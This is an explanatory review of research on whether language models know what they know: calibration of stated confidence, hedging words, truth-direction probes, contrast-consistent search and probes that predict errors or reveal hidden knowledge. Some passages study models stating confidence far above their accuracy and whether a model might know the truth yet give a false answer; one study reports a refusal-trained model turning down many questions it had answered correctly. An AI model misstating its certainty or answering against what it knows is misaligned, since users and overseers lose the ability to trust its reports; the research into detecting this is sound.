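To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years, which the researchers compared with US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin,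 but by less than it should have. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too little to difficulty.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better on this test. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54.1% confidence and a score of 54.2%, while Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8% confidence and a score of 53.0%.

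Results for newer models vary widely. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

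The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right. But it may have only had to recognise the type of question, because the test mixed calculations with questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

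Some of the strongest models of 2026 still overstate their confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests whether models judging an author's age from their writing state higher confidence when they are right. For five of six frontier models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when they were wrong. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a confidence score was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. The task is narrow, however, and the result may not carry over to factual questions.

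### Whether hedging words match the samples

In ordinary conversation, a model is more likely to express doubt with a word like "possibly" than with a percentage. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such wording reflects how consistently a model gives the same answer. This differs from calibration, because a model whose wording matches its consistency could still be wrong.

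The faithfulness score compares how decisively a reply makes each claim with how consistently the model supports it. Each reply was split into separate claims. A language model rated the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, and consistency was the share of 20 further samples that supported it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. Suppose a reply describes Obama as "an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the claim about his profession has a decisiveness of 1 and all 20 samples support it, the gap is 0. If the claim about his birth year has a decisiveness of 0.5 and 18 samples support it, the gap is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the reply scores 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8.

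Across 16 models and ten datasets, Liu and colleagues found that models mostly used assertive language, whether or not their sampled answers to the same question agreed. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence improved faithfulness, the match between how confident an answer sounds and how consistent the samples are, by up to 61%. The ratings of how decisive an answer sounds are imprecise, and for short answers they correlated with human ratings at about 0.67.

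A model might also use "perhaps" consistently but differently from people, which would make human ratings of the word misleading. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the average consistency of a model's samples when it used that phrase, then used this average to predict consistency on other questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors (0.08 and 0.12), but its samples were about equally consistent whichever phrase it used, so their consistency was easy to predict and the phrases were not very informative.

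Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because of the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A reader may therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it uses "probably" or "I think".

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning training did not by itself make models' wording match their internal confidence more closely. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave percentages that matched their accuracy more closely, but this is a different measure, so the two results are compatible.

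Gani and colleagues also show how much a model's measured internal confidence depends on the method. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered 11% of the questions correctly, its average confidence was 0.70 when they resampled its reasoning steps, 0.61 when they used token probabilities, and 0.82 when they combined token probabilities with hidden states. The choice of method could therefore change whether a model's wording appears to match its internal confidence.

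### Learned phrasing or a reading of internal state

Even a well-calibrated self-report might not come from any internal sense of uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn simple rules, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Such a rule would often work, because models know less about rare things, and its output would look the same as a genuine report. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric". Training after pretraining also tends to make models more overconfident, so they may express less doubt than their output probabilities imply.

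*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten options each. The models answered 16 to 29% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation inside models, where the hidden-state direction that predicts accuracy was almost perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. This suggests that either can change without the other, though perpendicular directions can still carry correlated information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), however, cites evidence that models compute their stated confidence while producing the answer, and that it reflects more than the token probabilities.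 If so, stated confidence is more than a stock phrase, but it may not use the internal signal that best predicts errors.

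## Probes that separate true from false statements

A model's hidden states may contain information that is missing from what it says about its certainty. To look for this information directly, researchers have the model read sentences known to be true or false and train probes on the resulting hidden states. The model doesn't have to answer anything.

### Testing a probe on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data, so that it couldn't rely on features specific to one topic. They took facts from tables and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row, changing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements and their opposites, and two people checked them.

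They ran these 6,084 sentences through OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, two Meta models with about seven billion parameters each. Their probe was a small neural network, which is more flexible than a weighted sum. The table shows its accuracy on each topic after training on the other five. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Topic | Sentences | OPT-6.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
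| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

These figures come from the best of the five layers tested in each model, so they slightly overstate the probes' accuracy. For Llama 2, the middle layer did best, and the last layer averaged 71%. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) later reproduced the results with minor deviations and also found that middle layers did best.

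The wording of the sentences seems to have revealed little about whether they were true. When Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, its accuracy averaged 54%. OPT itself did no better when they prompted it with a few labelled examples and asked it to classify the sentences. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probe fit 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so memorisation explains some of the fit but not most of it.

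The probe's scores also reflected more than each sentence's probability under OPT. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because longer sentences and those with rarer words get lower probabilities. But the probe gave the false sentence a 3% chance of being true and the true one a 90% chance.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether a single direction could do the same work. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and chose simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. One of their methods takes the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones:

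w = μ_true − μ_false

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then *w*, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). A new statement has the hidden state (2.6, 4). Subtracting the overall average of (2, 1) leaves (0.6, 3), and the weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 3 = 1.2, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second entry, which might encode the topic, has no effect because its weight is 0. Logistic regression, the more common way to train a linear probe, can produce a direction that differs from the truth direction to avoid interference from another feature that overlaps with truth.

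The datasets included 1,496 statements that place a city in a country, 354 translations of Spanish words, and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark chose the false countries so that a sentence ending in "China", for example, was no more likely to be true than one ending in another country. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three training methods. The two topics have almost nothing in common except that some of the statements are true, so this is good evidence of a shared feature for truth.

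That feature might have been plausibility. Among the translations, truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.95. But negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, and for negated translations the correlation was −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of ordinary text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable. The truth probes must therefore have been reading something besides plausibility. (Shifting hidden states along these directions also changed the models' verdicts on statements, which probe accuracy alone can't show.)

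The statements were all uncontroversial, however, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes might track what people commonly believe instead of what is true. The two coincide for Spanish vocabulary, but a probe for common belief would mark a popular misconception as true.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023), found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences that contained "not". One would expect this failure if the probes detected association rather than truth. Paris and France are closely associated, so a probe for association would tend to label "Paris is in France" as true, but it would also tend to label "Paris is not in France" as true, because that sentence contains the same association.

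Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, two directions carry information about truth. Along the general direction, t_G, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, with or without a "not". Along the polarity direction, t_P, the sides swap when a statement is negated. A simplified version of the idea, after subtracting the average hidden state, is

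h ≈ τ t_G + τ s t_P,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *s* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one.

A probe trained only on ordinary statements sees the two directions together, so the difference between its averages points along t_G + t_P. A true negated statement has the hidden state t_G − t_P, and the probe's score for it is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

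If t_P is twice as long as t_G, with lengths of 2 and 1, the score is 1 − 4 = −3, and the probe classifies a true negated statement as false. If the lengths are equal, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negated statements correctly even though it was trained on none. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements prevents these errors, because the t_P terms cancel out of the averages and leave t_G.

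Marks and Tegmark's observations are consistent with this. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the true–false axis for city statements pointed the opposite way from the axis for negated ones. The two axes became perpendicular further on and aligned in later layers. Probes trained on both city statements and their negations also generalised better, mostly because they did better on negated translations.

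Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked this change through every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on ordinary city statements separated true from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. By the middle layers it worked on both. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.

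Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism was therefore sound, and it applies to any probe tested only on plain sentences. A researcher who stopped at layer 7 would have seen a nearly perfect score and had no reason to suspect that the probe failed on sentences containing "not". Models may still have a more general truth direction. According to Poulis and colleagues, the pair of directions in *Truth is Universal* is a temporary stage in the model's processing, and by the later layers a single direction mostly suffices to separate true from false statements.

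### Finding a direction without truth labels

All of these probes learn from labels, so they depend on people who already know which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended for questions that people can't judge. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that either a statement or its negation must be true, but not both.

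The method takes a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It runs both versions through the model and saves a hidden state for each. A linear probe turns these into p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), the probabilities that each version is true. Training then adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

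[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term enforces consistency, since it is zero only when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize this term, so the second term enforces confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Both terms are needed, because a probe could minimize the second alone by giving both answers to every question a probability of zero.

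Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The first term of the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The loss is higher if the probe assigns 0.5 to both versions (0 + 0.25 = 0.25), 0 to both (1 + 0 = 1), or 0.9 to both (0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45). To answer the question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

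A probe could make the loss zero without tracking truth by outputting 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states before training the probe. The loss also doesn't determine which of the two groups the probe separates is the true one. They tried both assignments on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so even a useless probe would score at least 50%.

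"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both answers were equally common, were right 67.2% of the time. For GPT-J, the only one of these models that generates text the way current chatbots do, CCS raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.7%, while the probe trained with labels reached 78.1%.

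In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA seemed to encode the right answer even when it gave a wrong one. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of false answers. The wrongly answered questions also lowered CCS's accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when it was applied to hidden states from the later part of the network.

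Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features other than truth can satisfy the same consistency conditions. For example, a probe for popular opinion would have a low loss, because if most people believe that cats are mammals, most people don't believe that they aren't. Even a probe that follows an arbitrary rule can satisfy the conditions. It might output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is exactly zero, and subtracting the averages doesn't rule it out if about half of the questions mention animals.

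Therefore, if CCS finds truth, it is because truth happens to be one of the most prominent features in the hidden states that fit the conditions, not because of the loss. On other data, a different feature might be more prominent.

Burns and colleagues have some evidence that their probes found more than a quirk of each dataset. A probe trained to tell whether Amazon reviews were positive averaged 71.8% accuracy when they transferred it to other datasets. That is about the same as training on each dataset separately, and a quirk of the reviews would be unlikely to transfer so well. Marks and Tegmark also found that this method, CCS, did about as well as supervised probes on the larger Llama 2 models, although they gave it matched pairs of statements that differed in little except truth. Neither result rules out that the probes detect another feature that accompanies correct answers in every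 dataset, such as whether most people would accept them. Most of the ten datasets Burns and colleagues used also involved identifying the sentiment of a review, the topic of an article or the ending of a story, and few tested whether a model could recall a fact.

### Why probes and answers disagree

When a probe gets more questions right than the model does, the model may have known the truth and given a false answer anyway, as the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper suggests. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance* on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probability each model gave to an answer with the output of a linear probe on its last layer.

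The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, but by very different amounts. For GPT-J, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.5% on BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions), from 84.1% to 88.6% on SciQ (science exam questions) and from 50.4% to 71.0% on CREAK (true and false claims that crowdworkers wrote).

If the models were knowingly giving false answers, they should often be confidently wrong when the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of these cases only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. Most disagreements had other causes. Often the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was close to undecided. A probe that gives the right answer a probability of 55% counts as correct, but this shows better calibration rather than hidden certainty. In other cases, the probe and the model were each better on different questions. On SciQ,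 a suitably weighted average of their probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, higher than either achieved alone, so the probe can't have contained everything the model used to answer.

The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of each task and the models were not. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe was still 1.7 points better on BoolQ. Part of what looks like concealed knowledge may therefore come from the original model handling the question format poorly. Both models are small and old, and neither had been through RLHF, so the results don't show how often the confident kind of disagreement occurs in current chatbots.

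### How far a truth direction carries

A linear probe trained on a suitable layer with varied data can separate true from false statements about simple facts that a model has learned well. Researchers still disagree about whether the direction it finds also works for other kinds of statements and in other contexts.

Poulis and colleagues tested this with nine tasks. The factual tasks ranged from single statements about cities to counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The others were arithmetic with one, two or three operations. A truth direction appeared in the early to middle layers for single facts, but much later for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists.

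At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single facts transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts, but not to counting over five cities. Training on lists of two cities, a harder task, didn't help much, and the AUROC on lists of five was only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain usable information about whether the count was right, but along a different direction. More surprisingly, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks, yet did much worse on sums with two operations.

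Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Some probes trained without the question failed sharply in certain layers when applied to the new hidden states. But asking the question made probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to facts, so a probe may find a more general signal when the model is already assessing the statement.

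Earlier text can have a similar effect. According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2025) that adding a premise before a statement can shift a probe's assessment of it. This shift can be appropriate, as when a reader wants to know what is true within a story where Berlin is the capital of France. But a probe that measures truth relative to the context is less useful for catching hallucinations, because a false claim early in a reply becomes part of the context for every later sentence. Azaria and Mitchell recorded the model's activations for each sentence separately and noted that a longer reply would mix information from correct and incorrect statements.

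Several other studies found similar fragility. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement but less well to question-answering benchmarks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the wording of test statements and found truth probes less robust than earlier work had assumed. Training probes on more varied data partly helps. In *On the universal truthfulness hyperplane inside LLMs* (2024), probes trained on a single task generalised poorly, but those trained on more than 40 datasets did better.

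Poulis and colleagues tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the limits they found may not hold for larger models. Marks and Tegmark had found that generalisation improved between 7 and 70 billion. In the Poulis study, the harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the decline. The study also didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so a probe could do poorly on three-step arithmetic because the model can't do the sum.

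### From supplied sentences to a model's own inventions

Azaria and Mitchell made a first attempt to test probes on statements generated by a model. They gave OPT-6.7B a true statement, let it write the next one, and collected 245 factual claims this way. Three people checked the claims on the web and judged just under half to be true. The researchers then applied probes trained on their own true and false sentences to these claims.

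The probe on the best layer classified 64% of the model's own statements correctly, compared with 71% of supplied sentences on new topics. Its AUROC was 0.76, so its ranking of statements by likely truth carried over better than its cut-off. The probes had called about 70% of the model's statements true, perhaps because they sound plausible. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to choose a stricter cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A probe trained on textbook sentences thus still gave some information about generated ones, but it needed a sample of labelled output to set the cut-off. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, and the researchers had no explanation for this. The figures are rough because there were only 245 statements and some labels were debatable. For example, "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" is false overall but true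 in winter.

Another difference is that the probe reads a hidden state at the end of a sentence, after the model has written it. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that begins a sentence about Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, with the words "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". Morocco is a kingdom, so no correct ending is left, and the model writes "Niger". A probe might detect the error at the full stop even if the hidden states contained no sign of it when the model chose "republic". Detecting false sentences this way therefore doesn't show that the model represented the error while writing them.

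The false sentences in these datasets are also unlike hallucinations. A random swap produces "The city of Baghdad is in China", which contradicts something the model has almost certainly learned. A hallucination is usually the model's own best guess, and often there is no stored fact for it to contradict. For an arbitrary fact missing from the training data, the most a probe could detect is that the model doesn't know, and a probe trained only on the labels true and false has no category for that. In *The trilemma of truth in large language models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise the use of two categories in this kind of research and propose classifiers with more. Probes trained on the model's own answers can test whether hidden states register ignorance while the model is making something up.

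## Probes that predict errors in a model's own answers

To train a probe on a model's own answers, researchers have the model answer questions and label each answer right or wrong. These labels replace the true and false labels used for supplied sentences. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* with two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The models could phrase their answers freely, and the researchers excluded replies in which a model declined to answer.

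### Where in an answer the signal lies

Earlier studies mostly read the hidden states at the last token of the reply or of the question. Orgad and colleagues compared positions and found that the signal of whether a reply was right was strongest at the "exact answer tokens", the part that determines its correctness. If a model replies that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, that part is "Hartford". The signal was already strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began and peaked at the exact answer. It rose again near the end of the reply, to a lower peak.

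The table gives the AUROC of several error detectors for Mistral 7B Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Detector | Trivia | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
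| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, so the first detector uses only the model's output. The probe beat this detector by a smaller margin on Llama 3 8B Instruct, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 on trivia and 0.95 against 0.89 on mathematics.

The probe at the end of the question can't be reacting to a wrong answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet. It may detect that the model lacks the relevant fact, or only that the question looks hard. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts errors before the answer starts, by training a probe on every layer and averaging the probes' scores. It was tested on six models and four benchmarks, and had the highest AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of the 24 combinations. In 18 of the 24, however, the prompt supplied the statement to be judged.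 The models wrote their own answers only in the six combinations that used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Poor transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROC values were above 0.5, but none could fall below it, because the researchers scored an AUROC of 0.3, for example, as 0.7 to allow for signals that reverse between tasks. The values are therefore weak evidence that the probes found a general signal of truth. On a new task, a probe rarely did better than the lowest-logit detector, which uses the model's own output scores.

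Probes did transfer between some tasks requiring similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles, or different tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one. Poulis and colleagues found something similar for supplied sentences, where the direction for simple facts did not work for counting. An error detector's good score on trivia is therefore no evidence that it will work on legal questions.

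### Hidden knowledge

A probe can also help choose between a model's answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. On trivia, this hardly helped with questions that Mistral 7B Instruct usually got right. On some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples, it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The hidden states therefore seemed to contain information about which answer was right, even when the model seldom gave that answer.

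Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this observation into a definition. They point out that a probe can succeed at marking single answers by detecting uncertainty, and that a model can register that an answer is wrong without having the right one. They therefore compare answers to the same question. For each question, they pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one and define the model's knowledge as

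K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how three methods scored six answers, using Gemma 2 9B.

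| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW" and ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers but ties it with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, but it gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of less than 50% and "Volvo" only 8%. K depends only on the order of the answers, so it can be perfect even when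 the probe gives the right answers low probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues applied the definition to about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and used a language model to grade them. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the reference answer, so they added it. They computed the internal score with a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed a question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to compare answers about which the model had some information.

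The probe gave a higher average K than any of the three external scores for every model and every kind of fact. The third score was the probability of generating the answer, adjusted for length. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score. For Llama it came fairly close to the probe, which suggests that Llama could often recognise right answers that it was unlikely to produce.

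In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer (for example, "Volvo Buses") above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found that 7.2% of the questions met a stricter standard, in which no correct answer of any wording had appeared, the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, and the probe ranked every pair correctly.

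This knowledge is hard to use. With their usual decoding, which produces a single answer, the models were right on 21.2% of questions. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the missing reference answers to the samples would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already having those answers.

The 9% warrants some caution because the wrong candidates were the model's own guesses, while the reference answer came from a database, and a probe might respond to that difference. Adding wrong answers that the model had also never generated, and counting how often the probe ranked them first, could check this. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a related control in a test that needs no probe. The test gives the model only the first token of the right answer, leaves it to produce the rest, and compares the result with what happens after the first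 tokens of wrong answers of the same type and similar probability. According to the paper's summary of earlier work, Calderon and colleagues found in 2026 that frontier models are also limited by recall rather than storage. Gekhman and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because their method needs a lot of computation, so the size of the gap in much larger models is unknown.

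### Recall or truth

In the Volvo example, the model's wrong answer drew on a real association between "B58" and BMW. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states give little warning of such errors, because they mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

In the main example from Cheang and colleagues, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. A model can use this association both to answer correctly about Obama's life in Chicago and to answer wrongly that he was born there. (Their example of a correct answer, that he studied in Chicago, is false. He taught law there.) If both answers come from the same process, the hidden states may look alike. Cheang and colleagues call the false birthplace an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination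 is an error that doesn't rest on a strong association with the subject, as when a model with no information about a Brenda Johnston answers that she was born in Portland.

To sort errors into these two groups, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens. They then repeated the run while blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the tokens of the subject's name. If the model had relied on what it had stored about the subject, the probabilities should change a lot. The researchers measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

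JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2,

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking. Suppose "Chicago" has a probability of 80% before blocking and 20% after it, with a single alternative taking up the rest. The divergence is then about 0.19, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. The researchers set the cut-off at the average divergence for the model's correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and errors below it as unassociated.

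Llama answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. It made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Detectors trained to separate each group of errors from the correct answers had the following AUROC values.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's tokens | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
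| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Popularity, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, predicted unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, without using the model. A probe could score highly on these errors just by detecting that the subject is obscure.

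The researchers also trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, using 1,000 of these errors as examples to refuse and 1,000 correct answers as examples to keep. The model then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. But it also refused 29.5% of prompts it had answered correctly, and it refused prompts that had led to associated errors no more often (28%). When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

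Part of this contrast results from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated if the output depends on the subject at least as strongly as the average correct answer does, and as unassociated if it depends on the subject less strongly. Any detector that picks up this dependence will therefore do better on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels lead them to expect the strong effect of attention on associated errors. As independent support, they offer two further tests, in which corrupting the hidden states of the subject's tokens or of the last token also changed correct answers and associated errors more than unassociated errors. This support is only partly independent, since a subject's hidden states influence the answer largely through the attention that the sorting test blocks.

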